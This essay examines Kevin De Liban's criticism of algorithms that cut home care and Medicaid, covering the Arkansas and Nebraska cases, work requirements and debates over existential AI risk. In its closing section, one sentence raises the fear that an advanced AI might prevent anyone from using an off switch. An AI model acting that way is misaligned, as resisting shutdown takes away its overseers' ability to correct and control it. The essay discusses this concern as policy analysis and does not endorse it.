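The state starts with one county, where 600 people get home care. Three months later, 25 percent of the people reassessed there have lost hours of care, 11 on average. Switching the system off returns the decision to the nurses, and anyone who went without care can sue for compensation.

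Arkansas made no forecast of its cuts, so even the trial run on old assessments would have been a large improvement. But the list has some gaps. If the software leaves out diabetes, as Arkansas's did, both the forecast and the real results will omit it, and the two may agree. Someone has to work through cases by hand to find that kind of error, which is a good reason to insist on disclosure.

Three months is also rather short. If the state reassesses people once a year, only about 150 of the 600 will have been assessed under the new system by then, and it may take longer for the loss of care to put someone in a nursing home.

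Along with the off switch, the imagined state needs a lawful replacement ready. Arkansas said it had none in 2018, and new applicants waited months without care. The state should therefore get federal approval for the replacement before it launches anything.

### The Nebraska lawsuit

TechTonic Justice has joined a lawsuit in Nebraska over a dispute similar to the one in Arkansas. On 1 July 2025 the state began using tools from interRAI, the research group behind the Arkansas sorting rules, to set budgets for people with developmental disabilities. An assessor reads a person's records and interviews the person, relatives and care providers. Software then uses the answers to place the person in a group with similar needs. Each group has an index number, with 1.0 meaning average resource use, and the state uses cutoffs on this index to assign a budget tier.

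Nicholas Bessey, who has a developmental disability, had received a high level of services for 14 years. In September 2025 the state wrote to his sister and guardian, Angela Bessey, that his budget level would be "Intermediate" and "has not changed". The letter gave no dollar amount, but the state was cutting his budget by 35 percent, from about $194,000 a year to about $126,000. These details come from Legal Aid of Nebraska's *First Amended Petition for Review of an Administrative Agency Decision* (2026), filed in March.

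She appealed, and at a hearing in January 2026 she pointed out wrong answers in the assessment, including some about his health conditions, medications and need for help with meals. The state upheld the cut because she had not shown that correcting any answer would change his funding. But his lawyers say the state has never published the method that turns answers into tiers. If so, she had no way to show this, because only the state could calculate the effect of a correction.

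The lawyers combine the two arguments that Legal Aid used in Arkansas into a single case. They say that the letter and the secrecy of the criteria violate due process, and that Nebraska should have adopted the criteria through rulemaking, with a public hearing. They add that state law requires an "objective assessment process", and that nobody can judge whether a secret process is objective. They want the court to restore Bessey's budget or order a lawful reassessment, and to stop the state from using the system until it adopts proper rules. They also ask that people whose funding rose be allowed to keep the increase, which is sensible because any such formula benefits some people. According to the petition, its filing puts the decision against Bessey on hold under state law.

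De Liban's comment on the case, in the National Health Law Program's *Nebraskan with Disabilities, Backed by Four Nonprofits, Sues State*, was that people lose health care, go hungry or can't pay bills "everywhere these technologies are used". That is too sweeping for Nebraska, where more people have moved up a tier than down. The state's health department defends its system in Nebraska DHHS's *Implementation and Use of Assessment Tools for Developmental Disability Waiver Participants Report* (2026), which covers 4,570 reassessments up to May 2026:

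| Change in budget tier | New interRAI system | Old system, 2018 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 53% | 77% |
| Increase | 24% | 12.5% |
| Decrease | 17% | 10% |

The remaining 5 percent or so under interRAI changed programmes or had no earlier tier to compare. The department argues, fairly, that the old figures understate how often needs fell. Under the old system, people were reassessed only when their care team asked, and nobody had a reason to ask if it might lower the budget. Supervisors now also review every assessment that would reduce someone's funding or services.

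Counting tiers doesn't show how much money people lost, and Bessey's reassessment alone would take away about $68,000 a year. The percentages also don't show whether the 785 people who dropped a tier or more needed less help. The department does explain some of its choices, such as asking about only the past three days for frequent activities because people remember those accurately. De Liban has said the public should know this sort of reason. But the report doesn't give the cutoffs between tiers, which Bessey's lawyers need most.

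The department also promised an outside review. Dunker (2026, *Nebraska HHS hires consultant to review disability assessment tool*) reported on 18 August that the department had chosen the firm Alvarez & Marsal. The next day, people with disabilities, their families and four state lawmakers gathered in Lincoln, where advocates asked Governor Jim Pillen to pause the cuts until the review was over (Gonzalez, 2026, *Advocates of Nebraska’s ‘most vulnerable’ call on Pillen to pause funding cuts*). On 31 August the department announced that it would instead choose a reviewer through open competition (Nebraska DHHS, 2026, *DHHS to Pursue RFP Process for interRAI Evaluation*).

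By October the Disability Alliance of Nebraska wanted Pillen to replace two top health officials (Reyes, 2026, *Nebraska disability advocates call for major change to DHHS over assessment frustrations*). So political pressure has had some effect in Nebraska, but the review will come more than a year after the launch, and De Liban would have wanted it before. In early December 2026 the National Health Law Program's case page for *Bessey v. Nebraska Department of Health and Human Services* listed no ruling.

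### Work requirements in 2018 and from 2027

By 1 January 2027, states that have expanded Medicaid to more low-income adults must require those adults to show at least 80 hours a month of work, school or volunteering, unless they are exempt. The rules will eventually apply to about 18.5 million people, according to Congressional Budget Office estimates cited by the Miami Herald (2026), and 5.3 million could lose coverage by 2034.

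Arkansas tried a similar rule in June 2018, and at first people had to report their hours online. More than 18,000 people lost coverage within months. De Liban was one of the lawyers for the Arkansans who sued. In March 2019 a federal judge stopped the programme because the federal government had approved it without properly considering how many people would lose coverage. In effect the court demanded a serious forecast of harm, which is on De Liban's list. That argument will be much harder to use now that Congress has written the work requirement into law.

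States are preparing partly by buying AI. Axios reports that Florida's legislature put an AI system for checking food benefit eligibility in its 2027 budget, and that some states are introducing chatbots to answer questions about Medicaid eligibility. De Liban advises states that can't vet such tools to use simpler methods. One would be to let people declare on a form that they meet the work rule. Georgetown CCF's *The New Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements Are Here* (2026) calls self-declaration central to limiting the harm and argues that the law already requires states to accept it.

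Political pressure may be greater this time because the rules apply to so many people. Matt Salo, a former head of the national association of Medicaid directors, warned in Axios' *Medicaid's work requirement crunch arrives* (2026) of "a political firestorm that nobody wants" if the rollout goes wrong.

### Current rules on automated decisions

Existing law covers only parts of what De Liban asks for. Due process, Medicaid's notice and hearing rules, state rulemaking laws and bans on discrimination apply to decisions made with software as they do to any others. A federal rule on home care also requires states to offer a grievance procedure, and Nebraska had one in place by July 2026.

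De Liban complained in early 2025 that the Trump administration had rescinded President Biden's protective guidance on AI. Even so, that April the White House budget office issued a memorandum that overlaps with his demands. It requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it and give people a way to appeal. But it doesn't bind the states, which run Medicaid, food benefits and unemployment insurance.

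Some states have added their own rules. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate and requires them to tell workers when they use it for decisions such as hiring. California's privacy regulations are due to require businesses, from January 2027, to notify people of many automated decisions and often to let them opt out. A 2026 Nebraska law led the health department to write manuals for its assessors. None of these measures would let a Medicaid recipient claim compensation for a bad formula.

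### The case for automatic approval

The best argument against De Liban's scepticism is that eligible people also lose benefits because of paperwork, which automation can spare them. In 2023 and 2024, after a pause during the pandemic, states rechecked the eligibility of everyone on Medicaid. CXOTalk's introduction to his interview lists the 25 million people who lost coverage as a failure of AI. Most of them lost it for procedural reasons, such as an unreturned form. States renewed coverage for more than 50 million people, over half of them automatically, using data the states already had.

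The automatic checks also made serious mistakes. Some states' systems assessed eligibility for whole families together, so eligible children lost coverage if a parent's renewal failed. In September 2023 the federal Medicaid agency said nearly half a million people would regain coverage. De Liban could fairly cite this as centralised error, although the agency was also able to find the fault and have states correct it in bulk.

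Nebraska started its work requirement early, on 1 May 2026, and is trying limited automation. Its Medicaid director, Drew Gonshorowski, said the state could use income and health data to confirm automatically that 74 percent of people comply or are exempt, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Nebraska begins Medicaid purge as work rules kick in*. If the software can only approve people, and passes everyone else to a human, its mistakes are much less dangerous, because a wrong approval costs the state money but doesn't take away anyone's treatment. De Liban's legitimacy test should probably allow this use, especially if the state first tries it in a few small counties, as Amanda Renteria of the nonprofit Code for America recommends for benefits software generally.

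He partly agrees, since he would welcome accurate automatic enrolment but doubts that unaccountable vendors will ever deliver it. He also says that if AI can't do this, it won't relieve poverty on a large scale in any other way. The successful automatic renewals are evidence against his pessimism. WNYC's *In Nebraska, Americans begin to lose Medicaid under Trump's work rules* reports that the state also runs its own eligibility system. Nebraska therefore depends less on the vendors he distrusts.

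Medicaid work rules put people at risk of losing coverage when the data can't confirm that they comply or are exempt. KFF's *A Closer Look at Nebraska* puts the number of enrollees who could be affected at about 72,000, which would leave roughly 19,000 to prove their own compliance or exemption. The state estimated that only about 200 people lost coverage on 1 August, the first date anyone could. By 30 September, however, Georgetown CCF was attributing growing losses to red tape. Pradhan (2026), in *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules*, reports that clinics and advocates have seen many problems, and that a hospital told Eli McCreary of Omaha he had lost his coverage shortly after he was diagnosed with kidney cancer.

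Outsiders will struggle to measure how common such cases are. According to Georgetown CCF's *Tracking Nebraska Implementation of H.R. 1 Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements*, Nebraska is one of 16 states that don't publish their own monthly enrolment figures for this group. The federal figures arrive six months late, so nobody could use them to make the three-month comparison De Liban wants. The insurers that cover these people will know sooner, because the state tells insurers whom it has removed and stops paying for those people's coverage.

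## De Liban on future and speculative AI risk

De Liban's demands concern software that agencies, landlords and employers already use. Much of the public argument about AI concerns existential risk, the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, and he has said very little about that. His most direct remark is in *Another AI Conversation*, a Rockefeller Institute of Government podcast episode he recorded in April 2026. He said people should treat AI tools as "incredibly dangerous", then explained, "my concern is not future robot overlords, Terminator kind of stuff". He was concerned about technology that already restricts people's opportunities.

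In the remark, De Liban explains what he works on, but not whether he thinks AI could one day escape human control. "Robot overlords" is a mocking phrase for that idea. On its website, TechTonic Justice writes that fears about AI "aren't just for a grim, imagined future". "Imagined" is also mildly dismissive, but by writing "just", the group adds present harms without ruling out future ones.

Extinction, superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and the research field of AI safety don't come up in De Liban's CXOTalk interview, his 2025 essay on AI and democracy, or a long run of Bluesky posts he wrote or shared between June and November 2025. Citing him as either a denier of existential risk or a believer in it is therefore a guess.

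De Liban objects to how much attention the newest systems get. TechTonic Justice complains in the summary of its 2024 report that popular discussion centres on AI that generates text and images, although older automation has caused harm for decades. He told Legal Talk Network's *Preventing Harm Amidst the AI Hype* (2025) that the new technology had changed less for his clients than people might expect. He thought it mainly made automated decisions look more legitimate, which encouraged institutions to use more of them. In mid-2026 he told Rising Up With Sonali, an interview series, that "mass suffering" was already happening and was "about to intensify".

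### AI and authoritarian government

De Liban's own large-scale fear is that AI threatens the survival of the United States as a democratic society. He told CXOTalk that AI is "uniquely suited to authoritarianism" because its decisions come like an oracle's, without reasons or any chance to disagree.

This describes how the Arkansas and Nebraska formulas felt to the people subject to them, but officials in both states chose not to explain the formula. An expert witness worked through the Arkansas rules by hand in court, so they could be understood. Governments also refused to give reasons long before they had computers. The description suits large language models better, since even their developers only partly understand how they reach an answer. Software can also replace officials who might refuse an unlawful order, which seems a better reason to link AI with authoritarian rule. De Liban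 mentions plans to automate federal jobs, but mainly as a threat to middle-class employment.

In *Austerity Intelligence* (2025), an essay for Tech Policy Press, he also argues that AI drives people who are struggling to get by out of politics, so those who remain are richer. Voting, going to meetings, contacting officials and suing all take time, energy and money. When AI wrongly stops someone's benefits or helps a landlord evict them, they spend those resources on phone calls, food banks and pleading with the power company. He adds that low-income people have driven movements for rights that everyone now enjoys, such as the minimum wage, so their absence hurts others too.

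The argument is plausible, but De Liban cites no evidence that people who lose benefits this way become less active. Arkansas is a counterexample, since the cuts there led disabled people and their families to campaign until the legislature gave in. De Liban himself hopes the present crisis will provoke broad resistance. A benefit cut that Congress passes openly would also drain people's time and money, so this part of his case is mostly about austerity.

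Many AI experts share a version of De Liban's fear for democracy. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on which three kinds of AI risk most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. The centralisation of power came second, with 23.5 percent choosing it, behind weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 percent. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political harms of existing AI could make other threats to humanity worse. De Liban could use that argument to connect his concerns to existential risk, but he hasn't done so.

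### Whether the spread of AI is inevitable

Michael Krigsman, the host of CXOTalk, told De Liban he couldn't imagine AI not spreading everywhere the way the steam engine did. De Liban answered that societies often restrict technologies, for example by limiting where companies can build nuclear plants and how they run them. He said Ralph Nader's campaign for seat belts must have looked ridiculous at first, but now everyone accepts them. He thinks AI will become inevitable only if people fail to reckon with it in the next decade or two.

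His two examples support different conclusions. Seat belts made cars safer but didn't keep cars from filling the roads, so they are a precedent for regulating AI but hardly for having less of it. Nuclear power is closer to what he wants, but AI use is harder to detect than a reactor, since an employer can switch on a screening feature without any applicant knowing.

Limiting AI's use in particular decisions looks more feasible than limiting AI in general. A law that allowed only a nurse to reduce someone's home care, for example, would apply to one identifiable agency in each state, and anyone whose hours were cut could ask which nurse made the decision.

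De Liban has moved towards limits of this kind. In 2025 he said that using AI to deny home care might not be legitimate. By April 2026 he was calling for bans on using AI to make key decisions about people's lives, especially to deny health care. He told the Rockefeller Institute of Government that AI is "more defensible" when it is used to approve people, because someone wrongly refused has to fight a system they may not know exists.

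He would also slow adoption generally, even where a particular use is compelling, because of the costs of data centres, the growing power of a few companies, and misinformation. When the host, Joel Tirado, asked if he wanted to "pump the brakes" completely, he said "almost". He isn't a purist, though. He called Tirado's use of a chatbot to troubleshoot audio and video equipment harmless in itself, and he admitted to taking ride shares that depress drivers' wages.

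### Whether better AI would help poor people

De Liban doubts that more sophisticated AI will help poor people while the incentives stay the same. In *AI Means ‘Oh No’ for Low-Income Americans*, from early 2025, he also wrote that billions of dollars had failed to deliver better medical treatment, scientific advances or higher productivity.

The medical part of that remark is out of date. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports on a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. The scientific part was wrong even when he wrote it. In 2024 Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind had shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry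 for their work on AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures. De Liban was slow to update on medicine, still saying three months after the Swedish trial appeared that it wasn't clear any medical advance would come.

His argument from incentives doesn't need that premise. He told the Rockefeller Institute that even if AI produced better treatments, poor Americans wouldn't get them, because AI would have denied their insurance or their claim. A woman who has just lost Medicaid, for example, wouldn't benefit from a better way to read mammograms. If anything, the argument gets stronger as AI improves, because insurers will have a better tool for finding grounds to refuse claims. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer warn fellow critics that calling AI a bubble or a con isn't an adequate way to understand it. De Liban was still calling the industry "flailing" in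 November 2025, but he could take their advice without weakening his argument much.

The Swedish trial also supports an argument by Mila Gascó-Hernandez, a University at Albany researcher who appeared on the podcast with De Liban. She argued that American institutions shape how American governments use AI, and that other countries use it differently. Sweden offers breast screening to women regardless of income, so a better method can reach poor patients there. De Liban agreed that institutions matter, but said that America's history of racism and hostility to the poor is why AI shouldn't make these decisions in the US.

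De Liban's claim that sophistication hardly matters is too strong. Some errors serve nobody's purpose, such as the omission of diabetes from the Arkansas software. His essay describes systems that failed to recognise valid paperwork, or suspended people's benefits because of bank accounts they didn't own. A model that read documents accurately would make fewer of these mistakes, and even an indifferent agency might accept the improvement if it were cheap. But a more accurate model wouldn't help someone whose benefits the agency intends to cut.

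De Liban also writes in the essay that no use of AI has improved access to jobs, housing, health care, education or benefits on a scale that matches its harms. The automatic Medicaid renewals of 2023 and 2024, which count as AI under his own definition, undermine this claim. They improved access to health care on a large scale, though they may not outweigh all the harm.

De Liban's best reply is that newer systems will be harder to fight. If a nurse cut someone's hours, he could ask whether the patient had improved and, if not, why the hours had fallen. To challenge the algorithm, he had to get the code, understand it without any training in computer science, and find witnesses who could explain to a judge how it worked and why its result was irrational. He says he lost many individual cases because the judge deferred to the output. A language model would be even harder to challenge, because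 nobody could trace its answer through a list of rules.

But better AI can also help his side. When De Liban described the pages of code, Tirado suggested using an AI to decode them, and he joked that this might be the use case. Current models can explain that much code in minutes if the state hands it over.

He also says the Trump administration's use of the latest AI in Social Security offices has made people wait longer and miss benefits. The agency was cutting thousands of staff at the same time, so it is hard to know how much of this was due to AI.

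### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

Some critics who share De Liban's concerns go further and attack the idea of existential risk itself, including the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. Their list of harms resembles his, with discrimination in housing and health care near the top. They say that corporate labs' research "misdirect[s] regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios", and that the voluntary commitments AI companies made to President Biden in 2023 were toothless and hinted at an apocalypse instead of emphasising real risks. Duke University's *The AI Con*, the notice for a talk by Hanna, gives the answer "no" to the question of whether AI will take over the world. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that Nature's editors also urged people in 2023 to stop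 talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

De Liban hasn't adopted this argument. When he complains about hype, he means the promise that AI will do a great deal of good.

Whether talk of existential risk distracts from present harm does not depend on whether the risk is real. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions one version of the distraction claim, in which talk of extinction distracts by drawing hype and investment to AI. ChatGPT may instead have caused the investment, which may then have caused the worry about extinction. The AI researchers Jan Brauner and Alan Chan have responded to the distraction argument by saying that both kinds of risk deserve attention.

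Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risk makes people less concerned about AI's immediate harms. They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. One group read five news headlines with short opening texts about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

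The headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their effect on ratings of immediate harms was less consistent:

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18, significant | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
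| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

These results account for the large number of hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested. The only sign of distraction was the fall in perceived impact, which disappeared in the larger experiment. People in all groups also thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

This is good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines doesn't make people care less about bias or job losses. But a person can rate both kinds of risk highly without having to choose between them, while a legislative committee can hold only so many hearings and a foundation has a limited budget. Hoes and Gilardi didn't measure money or lawmakers' time, which mostly concern Hanna and Bender. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulatory attention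 as an open question. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, therefore goes too far in citing the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

De Liban's focus on present harms may be the better way to win public support for regulation. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they argue that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public pressure, and that concern rises when people hear about harms closer to their daily lives, such as losing work.

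### Where the two concerns share remedies

De Liban and people who fear extinction could support some of the same laws. In June 2025 he urged his followers to oppose a federal budget bill because it would stop states from protecting residents against AI. A ban on state AI laws would block rules about catastrophic risk as well as rules about public benefits. He also wants whoever sells or uses an AI system to prove beforehand that it is worth the risk. People worried about extinction would have even more reason than he does to support that requirement, because nobody could sue for damages after an extinction.

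Liability and off switches appeal to both camps too. With the benefits systems De Liban has in mind, the difficulty is getting officials to use an off switch, while people who worry about loss of control fear that an advanced AI might prevent anyone from using one.

The overlap has limits. Suppose a group worried about extinction sued AI developers under a state law against unfair business practices, hoping to stop work on the most advanced models. Like De Liban in Arkansas, the group would be applying an older law to AI because no AI-specific law gave it what it needed. But even if the group won, a state could keep cutting home care with a fixed scoring formula, which doesn't require an advanced model.
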